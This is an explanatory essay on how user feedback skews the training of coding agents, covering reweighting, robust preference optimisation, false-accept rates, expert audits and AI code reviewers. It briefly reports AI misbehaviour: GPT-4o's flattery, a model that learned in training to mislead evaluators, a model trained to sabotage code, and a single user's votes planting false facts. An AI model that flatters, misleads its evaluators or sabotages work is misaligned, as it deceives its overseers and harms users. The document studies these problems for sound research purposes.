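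The GPT-4o case is mixed evidence for Cursor's argument. Real users helped expose the problem within two days of the full release, as the argument predicts, but the small group in the A/B test had rated the update well. The flattery was also easy to see once people looked for it, while a subtle bug in a program can stay hidden for months.

The invented example shows how training can favour a version even when bug reports show that it is worse. Version B's 1,200 extra acceptances a week come with 7,200 extra accepted faults. Suppose that one in ten of the faulty changes leads to a complaint in time for the next update. Complaints would rise from 240 a week to 960, and an engineer reading them would see at once that something was wrong. But if each acceptance earns one point and each complaint loses one, B still gains 1,200 points and loses only 720, so training still favours it. Training would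 favour A only if the penalty for a complaint were more than 1.67 times the reward for an acceptance, or more than 3.33 times if only one fault in twenty led to a complaint in time.

Cursor's argument therefore holds when users notice a fault soon enough and either the reward gives their complaints enough weight or an engineer acts on them. It is weakest for faults that only a careful reviewer would notice. Such reviewers may report these faults, but if they supply few of the decisions, their reports will be a small part of the total.

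Cursor measured improvements in Composer 1.5, with more edits surviving and fewer dissatisfied messages. These results could mean that the agent got better or that its faults became harder to see. Cursor hasn't published either figure separately for heavy and light users, or for people who check closely and people who don't. No vendor has published such a breakdown, so there is no direct evidence that deployed coding agents drift towards their least careful users, and little evidence against it.

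## Choosing whose judgement counts and reweighting to match

If the busiest users have too much influence on an agent, its developer can give their signals less weight in training. How much less depends on the target population, the people the agent is meant to satisfy. The developer has to choose that population before calculating the weights. Otherwise, the people who use the agent most become the target by default.

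### Decisions, users or experts

Counting every decision equally is defensible. Heavy users have more at stake than occasional ones, and an average over decisions measures how often the agent satisfies whoever is using it. But heavy use can result from not checking the agent's work. Someone who skips reading the code can get through more proposals in an hour, so a plain average gives them more influence.

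Counting every user equally removes this advantage. It also limits what one determined person can do to the model. Hillel and colleagues, for example, taught a model false facts with a single user's votes. But equal weighting also means that someone who tried the agent once counts as much as someone who depends on it. Researchers often leave such people out. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of what developers at Google type to a coding assistant, covers only people who made more than 10 requests in nine weeks, to exclude those who were just trying the tool. The cut-off came from the median, so it removed roughly half of the users. That is reasonable in a study of substantial conversations, but a training team that copied it would ignore the feedback of about half its users.

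A developer can also give priority to experts' judgement. The Qwen Team did this in effect when it trained on the reactions of senior engineers, and its model improved on benchmarks that don't depend on anyone's approval. Experts notice faults that other people miss, and faulty code also hurts people who never use the agent, such as the customers of a shop whose website the agent built.

One objection to relying on experts' judgement is that novices use these agents too, and their needs differ. A beginner may need an explanation where an expert wants a short patch, and experts rarely ask a beginner's questions. Novices also had the lowest success rate in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, so a reward built from experts' sessions would contain little information about the kinds of sessions that fail most often.

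The reply is that novices want working code as much as anybody does but can't always tell whether they have it. If experts judge whether the code works, novices get what they would have chosen if they could see its faults. This is a good argument for letting experts judge correctness, but it doesn't extend to how much the agent should explain or when it should ask a question, because novices know better than experts what helps them.

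*Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of English conversations with the Copilot chatbot, gives some support for separating the two kinds of judgement. Users were more satisfied when the chatbot answered at a proficient or expert level, which in most conversations was above their own, but they engaged more when its level was close to theirs. The study used predicted labels for both expertise and satisfaction, so the result is only suggestive. A developer could act on it by giving careful or expert reviewers most of the weight on whether code is right, and all users equal weight on whether the help suited them. No published experiment seems to have tried this with a coding agent.

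### Putting the worst-served group first

Another possible target is whichever group the agent currently serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take this from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which holds that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. For a model π, the objective is

maximise over π: min over groups u of F_u(π)

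where F_u(π) is the average reward that group u gets from the model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Training on a single reward provably leaves some groups worse off. If a group supplies a share η of the data and its preferences differ from the others' by a margin ε, its loss compared with a model trained for it alone is at least a constant times ε(1 − η). This minimum loss grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more unusual.

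The method sorts users into groups without needing group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, refits each model on the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps. The training step then finds the group with the lowest score and updates the language model in that group's favour.

In the larger experiments, GPT-4 played two groups of users with opposed tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 66.8% of the time and the other's 70.4%. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The language model trained on the unbalanced data beat its starting version in 55.1% of comparisons judged by the majority's taste and 45.1% judged by the minority's. When training instead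 prioritised the worst-off group, those figures were 57.5% and 60.0%. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, though the minority's 15-point gain is harder to dismiss.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use a more gradual version in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They train directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model, and keep a weight for each group. When the model predicts a group's choices badly, they multiply that group's weight by exp(step size × loss), then rescale all the weights to sum to one.

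They compared adaptive weights with ordinary training and with fixed weights that compensate for group size. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, fixed weights did nearly as well as adaptive ones. Where the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, only the adaptive weights helped. The result was similar in a test on survey answers from five countries, where the adaptive weights rose for two groups that the model had predicted poorly from the start. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, one of these two was Japan, which supplied the most data, so compensating for size would have wrongly lowered its weight.

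Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances conservatism against average performance. Their method also puts the group's label into the prompt, so a developer has to know a user's group both during training and while the agent is running.

A more basic difficulty with coding agents is telling who is worst served. In the invented example, careful reviewers accept far fewer of version B's changes than quick reviewers do, so a rule based on acceptance would treat them as worst off and choose version A. Version A is better, but the rule chooses it only because the strictest group happens to be the best judge. If twenty users refused nearly everything because they were testing the agent's limits, they would become the worst-off group, and the agent would be trained to satisfy them instead. The rule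 would also fail to detect that the quick reviewers are badly served, because they don't notice it themselves.

### A separate behaviour for each group

A developer can avoid some of these trade-offs by adapting behaviour to different users. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the view that no single set of preferences fits all users. Jackson and colleagues may adapt behaviour to particular organisations that use Composer. A small organisation may not produce enough signals to train on, but *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a possible solution, in which a small add-on module learns from many groups how preferences vary. The module then needs only a few examples from a new group to steer the model, without retraining the model.

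Personalisation works well where people legitimately differ, such as on naming conventions, the length of explanations, or how often to ask before acting. It works badly for correctness, because quick reviewers would get version B. The survey also notes that one person's preferences change with the context. A careful engineer who accepts a throwaway script without reading it shouldn't then get careless work on the payment system. A developer who personalises an agent should therefore let each group choose its style but hold its code to the same standard for all of them.

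### Calculating the weights

Once the developer has chosen a target, reweighting makes the data match it by counting some signals more and others less:

weight = group's share of the target population ÷ group's share of the data

Suppose the developer in the invented example decides to count users equally. Quick reviewers are 40% of the users and make 80% of the decisions, so each of their decisions gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Careful reviewers are 60% of the users and make 20% of the decisions, so each of theirs gets 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. A careful reviewer's decision then counts six times as much as a quick reviewer's, which offsets the fact that quick reviewers make six times as many decisions per person. In training, the weight multiplies that decision's term in the policy gradient.

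The developer can do this without knowing which users are careful. Weighting each decision by one divided by the number of decisions that person made has the same effect and requires only an account number.

The weights put version A back in the lead, by 64% to 56%. A's changes are sound 60% of the time and B's 40%, so the true gap is 20 points. The weighted gap is only 8 because quick reviewers accept B's hidden faults and still have 40% of the weight. Only giving them zero weight would recover the full gap. If careful reviewers also miss some faults, at the rates suggested by the experiment with time-limited evaluators, A's lead shrinks to the 0.3 points calculated earlier.

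Weights also make the result noisier, because it depends more heavily on fewer decisions. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted decisions that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

where w is the weight of a single decision. Here the weights add up to 24,000 × 0.5 + 6,000 × 3 = 30,000, and their squares to 24,000 × 0.25 + 6,000 × 9 = 60,000. The effective sample size is therefore 15,000, half the number of decisions recorded.

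Even 15,000 is too optimistic, because one person's decisions resemble each other. Sixty decisions from one programmer on one project say less about the agent than sixty from different people. If each person makes m decisions, and r measures how alike two decisions by the same person are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the usual correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1) × r

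If r is 0.05, a quick reviewer's 60 decisions are worth about 15 independent ones, and a careful reviewer's 10 are worth about 7. The effective size of the weighted sample falls to about 8,800, but that of the unweighted sample also falls, from 30,000 to about 8,700. The weights therefore don't reduce the effective sample size in this case, because the data they discount was mostly repetition.

If the developer collected one such week from each version, the weighted difference between the versions would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect a lead of 8 points but not one of 0.3. Small groups may become harder to measure as agents work for longer without supervision. Jackson and colleagues expect users to react less often but more clearly, since they will be judging a finished task instead of a single edit.

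### Caps and gentler weights

Real users vary much more than these two groups do. If someone made only one decision in a week, it would get 60 times the weight of each decision by a quick reviewer, so one slip of the finger could noticeably affect training. Developers have several ways to limit this.

A per-user cap keeps at most a fixed number of decisions from each person. In the invented example, a cap of 10 a week leaves 4,000 quick decisions and 6,000 careful ones, the same 40:60 split as the weights. The team should pick each person's decisions at random, because the first ten of the week would all come from Monday's work. A cap is simple and stops one account from flooding the data, but it discards information. A cap of 30 a week would be too loose, because it would only bring A and B level.

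Clipping sets a maximum weight. If the developer clips the careful reviewers' weight from 3 to 2, the two groups count equally and A's lead drops from 8 points to 5, but the effective sample grows. Another compromise is to divide each decision's weight by the square root of the number of decisions that person made, which reduces the heavy users' influence without removing it.

| Method, in the invented example | Quick reviewers' share of the weight | A's lead over B | Effective sample size, decisions independent | Effective sample size, r = 0.05 |
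|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 80% | −4 points | 30,000 | 8,700 |
| Divide by the square root of each person's decisions | 62% | +1.4 points | 25,000 | 10,200 |
| Cap of 20 decisions per person | 57% | +2.9 points | 14,000 | 8,100 |
| Weights of 0.5 and 3, clipped at 2 | 50% | +5 points | 19,200 | 9,800 |
| Weights of 0.5 and 3 | 40% | +8 points | 15,000 | 8,800 |
| Cap of 10 decisions per person | 40% | +8 points | 10,000 | 6,900 |

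After accounting for the repetition, the choice of method changes the noise much less than it changes the estimated acceptance rate. The table's calculation is for an average acceptance rate and treats every decision as equally variable, so the noise in an actual training update could behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that such weights help in practice, though it comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, and not from coding agents. *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) compares several weighting formulas. Inverse square-root weights, capped weights and two other schemes all beat equal weighting, and a logarithmic formula did best. On every dataset, results improved for both the 1,000 least active users and the other users. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on unweighted records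 overfits to its most active users. The earlier result from OPPO's phone assistant is consistent with this explanation.

Inverse-propensity weighting weights each signal by one divided by its chance of entering the data. In the earlier one-day sample, each careful reviewer had a 40% chance of appearing, so only about 240 of the 600 did. A weight of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 makes those 240 people stand for all 600. The method is exact when the chances are known, but developers usually have to estimate them, and when a chance is low, a small error in the estimate changes the weight a lot. If the true chance is 2% and the estimate is 1%, the weight is 100 when it should be 50.

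### Repairing a badly skewed sample

Opinion polling provides a severe test of this kind of correction. For *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues surveyed 345,858 Xbox players in daily polls over the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men were 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. Without correction, the answers would have predicted a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

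The researchers had asked each person, before their first poll, for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. Every combination of answers formed a cell, which gave 176,256 cells, or fewer than two respondents per cell on average. Averages from such small cells would be useless, so they fitted a multilevel regression, a model that estimates each cell partly from similar cells with more data. They then combined the cells according to their size in the electorate:

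estimate = Σ N_j ŷ_j ÷ Σ N_j

where N_j is the number of voters in cell j and ŷ_j is the estimated support for Obama there. With only two well-filled cells, this is the same calculation as reweighting: (400 × 70% + 600 × 60%) ÷ 1,000 = 64%, A's weighted acceptance in the invented example.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate was 0.6 points from the result. The average error across the 50 states and Washington DC was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who can't have been common on Xbox, the method put support for Obama at 49.5%, against 48.5% in the exit poll. *Non-Representative Surveys* (Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild, 2017) also reports that a forecast from a single adjusted poll of this kind was at least as accurate as combinations of traditional polls.

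Pollsters had three advantages that an agent's developer may lack. First, they knew which traits drive people's votes. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also adjusted the Xbox data for party, much of the apparent movement in opinion turned out to be a shift in the mix of Democrats and Republicans answering. Second, exit polls gave them the size of each cell. Third, a vote for Obama meant the same thing whoever reported it, whereas accepting an agent's code is different evidence depending on whether the user read it.

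How well reweighting works depends partly on which traits are recorded. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a survey run through Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 points, while a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. The Facebook survey's weights covered age, gender and state but not education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. A Census Bureau survey that weighted for both education and race was still 14 points too high, so adding those traits isn't always enough.

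The effective sample size formula gives no warning of such errors, because it measures only noise. Bradley and colleagues use one that includes bias:

error = d × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of people recorded, σ the spread of the answers, and d the correlation between a person's answer and whether it was recorded. Suppose, in another invented case, that a vendor may train on half of all decisions, and that users accept 52.5% of the proposals in that half and 47.5% in the rest. The square root is then 1, σ is 0.5 and d is 0.05, so the recorded acceptance rate is 2.5 points too high. A random sample of 400 decisions would typically be about as accurate as the vendor's data, even if the vendor had recorded five million decisions.

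### Approval that leaves no signal

Weighting by group also can't fix a problem within each group, which is that users often like something and don't react. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tackle this with a method called ImplicitRM. It estimates separately how likely people are to like a response and how likely they are to act on it, for instance by copying it. In their notation,

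Y = Y* × T

where Y is 1 if the user copied the response, Y* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user was going to act on their opinion. A copy appears only when both Y* and T are 1. If p is the chance that the user likes the response and t is the chance of acting, the chance that an uncopied response was liked anyway is

p(1 − t) ÷ (1 − pt)

Suppose the probability p that a user likes a response is 0.6. People often copy factual answers, so the probability t of copying a liked response might be 0.9 for one of those, and the formula gives a 13% chance that the user liked an answer they didn't copy. For casual conversation, t might be 0.1, and the chance is 57%. The usual practice counts both uncopied responses as dislikes. ImplicitRM instead uses these probabilities as partial labels, updates its estimates of p and t, and recalculates.

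The researchers tested it on three public collections of rated responses. The ratings were real, but they simulated the missing feedback by hiding some of the positive ratings at random, at different rates for different responses. They then checked how well each method recovered the full ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that a method explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
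|---|---|---|---|
| Count every missing reaction as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain inverse-propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness of such methods here to their still treating a missing reaction as a dislike. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected method was largest, about 0.65, when only 10% of liked responses drew a reaction, and was about 0.10 when 90% did. The 10% case is more relevant to agents, because most of their work passes without comment.

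The word "unbiased" in the title overstates the mathematical guarantee, which holds if the estimated probabilities are correct. The logs show only the product of p and t. If people copy a response 30% of the time, everyone may like it and 30% of them copy it, or only 30% may like it and all of those copy it. The method has to infer which is the case from patterns across many responses, and the data can't fully confirm that the inference is right.

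ImplicitRM also assumes that every copy signals approval. The paper mentions misclicks as an exception for later work, but quick reviewers who accept faulty code break the assumption much more often. The estimates also depend only on the request and the response, not on the user. To capture how careful and quick reviewers react differently, a developer would have to add information about the user and test the result on real users.

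### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting only works for groups that appear in the data. If contracts keep every business account out, that group's share of the data is zero, and the formula for its weight divides by zero. A developer could give extra weight to freelancers who do similar work, but this assumes that freelancers judge code as employees do. The same problem arises with people who stopped using the agent before data collection began.

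Reweighting also depends on recording the right trait. Suppose the developer in the invented example weights users by whether they pay, and that quick reviewers are as common and as active on the free plan as on the paid plan, as are careful reviewers. The weighted data would match the user base's mix of plans, but quick reviewers would still have 80% of the weight within each plan, and B would still win.

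Counting every user equally avoids that mistake, but it works in the example only because most users are careful. If 800 of the 1,000 users were quick reviewers, a perfectly representative sample would give them 80% of the weight and B would win again. B starts winning at 667 quick reviewers. Nobody has published the proportion of quick reviewers among a real agent's users. The many vibe-coding sessions in *SWE-chat* make a majority conceivable, though they don't show how many users read the code.

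A developer in that position can choose a target that differs from the user base, such as the careful minority, and defend the choice by arguing that everybody wants code that works. The alternative is to keep all the users and correct for the faults that quick reviewers miss. Shi and colleagues used one weight for user activity and another for the reliability of each piece of feedback. The activity weight raised the click rate by about 6% in relative terms, and they credit the reliability weight with a gain of 19.6%. Clicks on a phone are very different from code review, but the comparison suggests that weighting feedback by its reliability can matter more than weighting it by who gave it.

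## Correcting for reviewers who miss faults

Reweighting changes how much each user's decisions count, but it can't make those decisions more accurate. In the invented example, counting every user equally recovers only 8 of the 20 points by which version A is better than version B. To recover the rest, a developer has to measure how often reviewers miss faults and then adjust the acceptance rates.

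### How often people miss faults

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2022) reports an early experiment in which 47 students and professionals worked on security-related programming tasks. Some had an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model that preceded the current agent of the same name. They wrote significantly less secure code than those without it and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

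*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) describes a harsher test of 30 experienced developers from three companies. One group had an autocomplete tool, another had a tool that writes whole blocks of code on request, and a third had no tool. The researchers had altered both tools to suggest insecure code. Depending on the weakness, 70% to 90% of developers with the code generator accepted a suggestion that put it in their program, compared with 30% to 40% of those with autocomplete. The groups were small, and developers without a tool often wrote flawed code too, but the gap is a reason to expect reviewers to miss more faults in code from an agent than from a tool like Tab.

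Professional developers also overrate their code, even when they know that security matters. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and told them that security would count. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in a Gmail inbox.

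No one produced a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody's connection code checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Only one of the 22 people who used Copilot on the connection task said their solution was insecure, and two of the 22 who used it on the Gmail task did. Without Copilot, the numbers were three and five, but the difference was not statistically significant.

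Copilot raised the share of people with a working Gmail program from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. A reward based on acceptance would probably go up for the working program without going down for the security holes.

These participants were judging code they had helped to write, whereas two newer studies examine people supervising agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) covers 71 attempts at tasks in which the agent's work contained a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure. In one task, the agent mishandled refunds when it added up a member's charges. Participants considered what could go wrong with the task's particular requirements in only 40 of the 71 attempts. Some saw evidence of the fault and still didn't fix it. Participants fixed just two defects through checks that weren't aimed at a specific risk.

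*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they read the usual log of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

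Reviewers who spend longer on code don't necessarily check it more closely either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eyes moved across it in much the same way, which suggests they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the reviewers found. In another review experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), telling reviewers that code came from an AI did not change how competent they thought its author was.

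None of these experiments shows clearly that experience helps people catch faults. Mousavi and colleagues found that less experienced developers judged the security of their own code less accurately, but the trend was not statistically significant. The developers who accepted the poisoned suggestions were experienced programmers without much knowledge of security. So a team can't infer its users' false-accept rate from their years of programming and has to measure it on its own product.

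### Measuring a false-accept rate

One method is to plant known faults in test tasks and count how many of the faulty changes users accept. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce many such faults. In the study, 917 programming students used teaching software that ran each piece of AI-written code against hidden tests. If the code passed, a language model wrote five versions, each containing a subtle bug. The student received the first version that ran but failed the tests, since the failure confirmed that the bug was a real fault.

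The students saw which tests had failed, so the study doesn't show how many bugs they would have missed. It does suggest that planted faults differ from natural ones. Students more often repaired a planted bug by editing the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. The AI's own mistakes often came from a misunderstood or incomplete request, and students tended to respond by rewriting the request. A false-accept rate measured on small planted bugs may therefore be inaccurate for an agent that solves the wrong problem. Using faults that experts have found in the agent's past work would make the planted faults more like natural ones.

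People may also check more carefully when they know they are being tested, and a team can't plant bugs in customers' real projects without consent. Volunteers for test tasks are probably more careful than average. Checking can also change with practice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants supervised the agent better in the second round.

The second method is to have experts re-review a random sample of real decisions. The sample must include rejected changes, because these show how often users turn down sound work. This method covers the agent's own faults in real projects, but experts are expensive and may not know what the user wanted. A team can sample only from accounts whose data it is allowed to read, so how often business users misjudge changes may stay unknown.

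Later outcomes, such as undone changes, bug reports and repairs, are easy to record and come from real work, but they reveal only the faults that somebody notices, so they are least reliable for hidden ones. In the invented example, quick reviewers accept 2,400 of version A's faulty changes a week and 9,600 of B's. If a quarter of A's faults come to light within a month but only one in sixteen of B's, users will undo 600 changes from each version, and the two will look equally reliable. Many outcomes also arrive too late for Cursor's five-hour training cycle, and people undo sound changes when their plans change.

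Automated scanners can find faults that no user has noticed, and the vulnerability counts in *SWE-chat* came from one. But scanners cover only some kinds of fault. Mousavi and colleagues found that a scanner with a reputation for precision missed the relevant errors in the connection code. No scanner existed for the errors in the Gmail task, so two people checked every program by hand.

Tracking how much of a change each user reads could help the team sort users into groups before measuring each group's rate. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbots' answers. A model using these signals correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred in 64% of cases, compared with 55% from the text alone. On longer answers, the mouse followed the eyes closely because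 people had to scroll, so how far a user scrolls in a code editor before accepting a change could indicate how much of it they read. However, these signals predict which answer people prefer, not whether it is correct.

### From acceptance to sound work

Once a team knows the false-accept rate, it can estimate the share of changes that are sound by rearranging the earlier formula for the acceptance rate:

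sound share = (acceptance − false-accept rate) ÷ (acceptance of sound work − false-accept rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the invented example, quick reviewers accept all sound work, 25% of A's faulty changes and two-thirds of B's, so

A: (70% − 25%) ÷ (100% − 25%) = 60%

B: (80% − 66.7%) ÷ (100% − 66.7%) = 40%

These are the true shares, recovered from the decisions of people who miss many faults. But if the team measured the false-accept rate on version A and reused it for B, the formula would give B (80% − 25%) ÷ 75% = 73%, 13 points ahead of A. Without any correction, B's lead among quick reviewers is only 10 points, so using an outdated rate is worse than not correcting at all. The team has to measure the rate again for each version because training can raise it, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

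The estimate also becomes less stable as reviewers miss more faults. If the team measures both false-accept rates 5 points too low, A's estimated share rises from 60% to 62.5%, but B's rises from 40% to 48%. With 200 planted faults per version, the standard error of the estimated share is about 1.6 points for A and 6 points for B. If reviewers accepted faulty work as often as sound work, the formula would divide by zero.

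The developer can also apply the correction to the training reward. If quick reviewers accept all sound work and a share b of faulty work, each acceptance gets a reward of 1 and each rejection gets −b ÷ (1 − b). The reward for a rejection is then −0.33 for version A and −2 for version B, and the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, which are the true shares of sound work.

However, using a single false-accept rate for all of a group's decisions won't teach the model to avoid hidden faults. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged, because training responds only to differences between the rewards for different actions. Dividing every reward by the same number only makes that group count more. In version A, the correction would multiply quick reviewers' influence by 1.33, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. To steer the model, the correction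 needs a separate rate for each kind of change. For example, the rate should be higher for a patch that suppresses an error message than for a fix to a visible typo. The team then needs enough planted faults or expert reviews to measure each rate.

### Combining every acceptance with a small audit

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large set of unreliable judgements with a small set of reliable ones. Here the large set is every user decision, and the small set is a random sample that experts have audited. Counting an acceptance or a verdict of "sound" as 1 and a rejection or a verdict of "faulty" as 0, the estimate is

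sound share = average acceptance over all decisions + average of (expert verdict − acceptance) in the audited sample

Suppose experts audit 500 of each version's 30,000 weekly decisions. For A, about 8% of the audited decisions are acceptances of faulty changes, which each contribute −1, and the experts agree with the user on the rest. The estimate is 68% − 8% = 60%. The table shows the results if the experts make no mistakes and the decisions are independent.

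| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled acceptance | 68% | 72% |
| Average correction from the audit | −8 points | −32 points |
| Estimated sound share | 60% | 40% |
| Standard error, 500 audits plus all acceptances | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error, 500 audits alone | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Audits needed to match the combined estimate without acceptances | about 1,550 | about 540 |

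A's 30,000 acceptances and rejections improve the estimate as much as about 1,050 extra audits would, and B's as much as about 40. The estimate is less precise when users and experts disagree more often, so usage records add little where reviewers miss hidden faults. One refinement multiplies each user decision by a factor chosen to minimise the standard error, but for B the best factor, about 0.56, lowers it only to 1.9 points.

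The method doesn't assume that users accept all sound work, and it gives the right answer on average however poor their judgement is. But experts must audit a random sample. If they audited only changes that drew a complaint, the correction would apply only to those changes. A team also can't reuse the correction for the next version. Applying A's 8-point correction to B would give B 64%, again ahead of A.

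The main obstacle is the experts' time. At ten minutes per change, the limit Wen and colleagues set for their programming evaluators, 500 audits take 83 hours, which is a lot for a company that releases a new version every five hours. 500 audits are also enough to detect only large differences. Comparing two versions that are both about as good as A, with a standard error of 0.8 points, would take around 3,000 audits of each.

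### Weighting people by reliability

A team can try to learn which reviewers are reliable without experts. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for cases where several people judge the same items and nobody knows the right answers. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. It then estimates each person's error rates against those verdicts, uses the rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be sound, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

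The method weighs a person's acceptances and rejections separately. Suppose a careful reviewer accepts 95% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is sound by 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. If a quick reviewer accepts 95% of sound changes and 67% of faulty ones, his acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.4, so six or seven acceptances from reviewers like him carry as much weight as one of hers. His rejection still divides the odds by nearly 7. A developer could therefore give quick reviewers' acceptances little weight but still take their rejections seriously.

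This works if reviewers make mistakes independently. It fails when most of them miss the same faults. In this invented example, three quick reviewers and two careful ones all judge the same 100 changes from version B.

| Changes | Number | Three quick reviewers | Two careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | Accept | Accept |
| Hidden fault | 40 | Accept | Reject |
| Obvious fault | 20 | Reject | Reject |

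The majority accepts 80 changes, so the method starts by treating all 80 as sound. The quick reviewers then appear to be perfect, and the careful ones appear to reject half of all sound work. Repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates, so the method would teach the agent that careful reviewers are unreasonable. The true explanation fits the votes worse under the method's assumptions because it requires three people to have independently missed the same 40 faults.

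Expert verdicts on some of the items, or faults planted in them, would show which group was right. With coding agents, each change usually has one reviewer, the person who asked for it, so the team would have to show the same changes to several people. At that point it would already be running the planted-fault test.

### Can a language model replace the expert?

A language model could review every change in minutes, and it does well on familiar kinds of bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude found all five planted textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. When a bug took specialist knowledge to spot, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong interpolation method, and all five reviews objected to something else and declared the code correct. A panel of four models from three developers showed the same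 range. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines how false acceptances concentrate on specific types of bug. Adding more models to a vote won't help with faults that they all miss.

The verdict may also leave out a defect the model noticed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests Claude 5.5 models on patches that look right but are wrong. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the issue didn't require the behaviour in question. A team that records only "accept" or "reject" would lose these warnings.

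Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to improve the security of participants' code. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing checks on the server's name. In the Gmail task, it neither fixed nor mentioned three faults that every program contained. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations instead of its code. The detector was nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned through ordinary training to mislead evaluators.

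Giving experts an AI reviewer may not help much either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find additional minor issues but no additional severe ones, and did not save them time.

Researchers disagree about how useful user feedback is, and the answer depends partly on whether language models can judge it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took chatbot conversations in which users had complained about an answer. They had a stronger model rewrite each answer, either using the complaint or starting from scratch, and trained small models on the results. Using the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions.

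Praise was also misleading. Some users in the data praised the chatbot for going along with harmful requests it should have refused, so a reward based on praise would have encouraged it to do so again.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is useful and that the automated judges fail to detect its usefulness. They planted errors in good answers to hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and asked a model to improve the answers with or without feedback. The table gives the share of errors that the larger of their two models fixed.

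| What the feedback told the model | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% |

Like the second row, an undone change shows that something was wrong but not what. A written complaint is often more useful.

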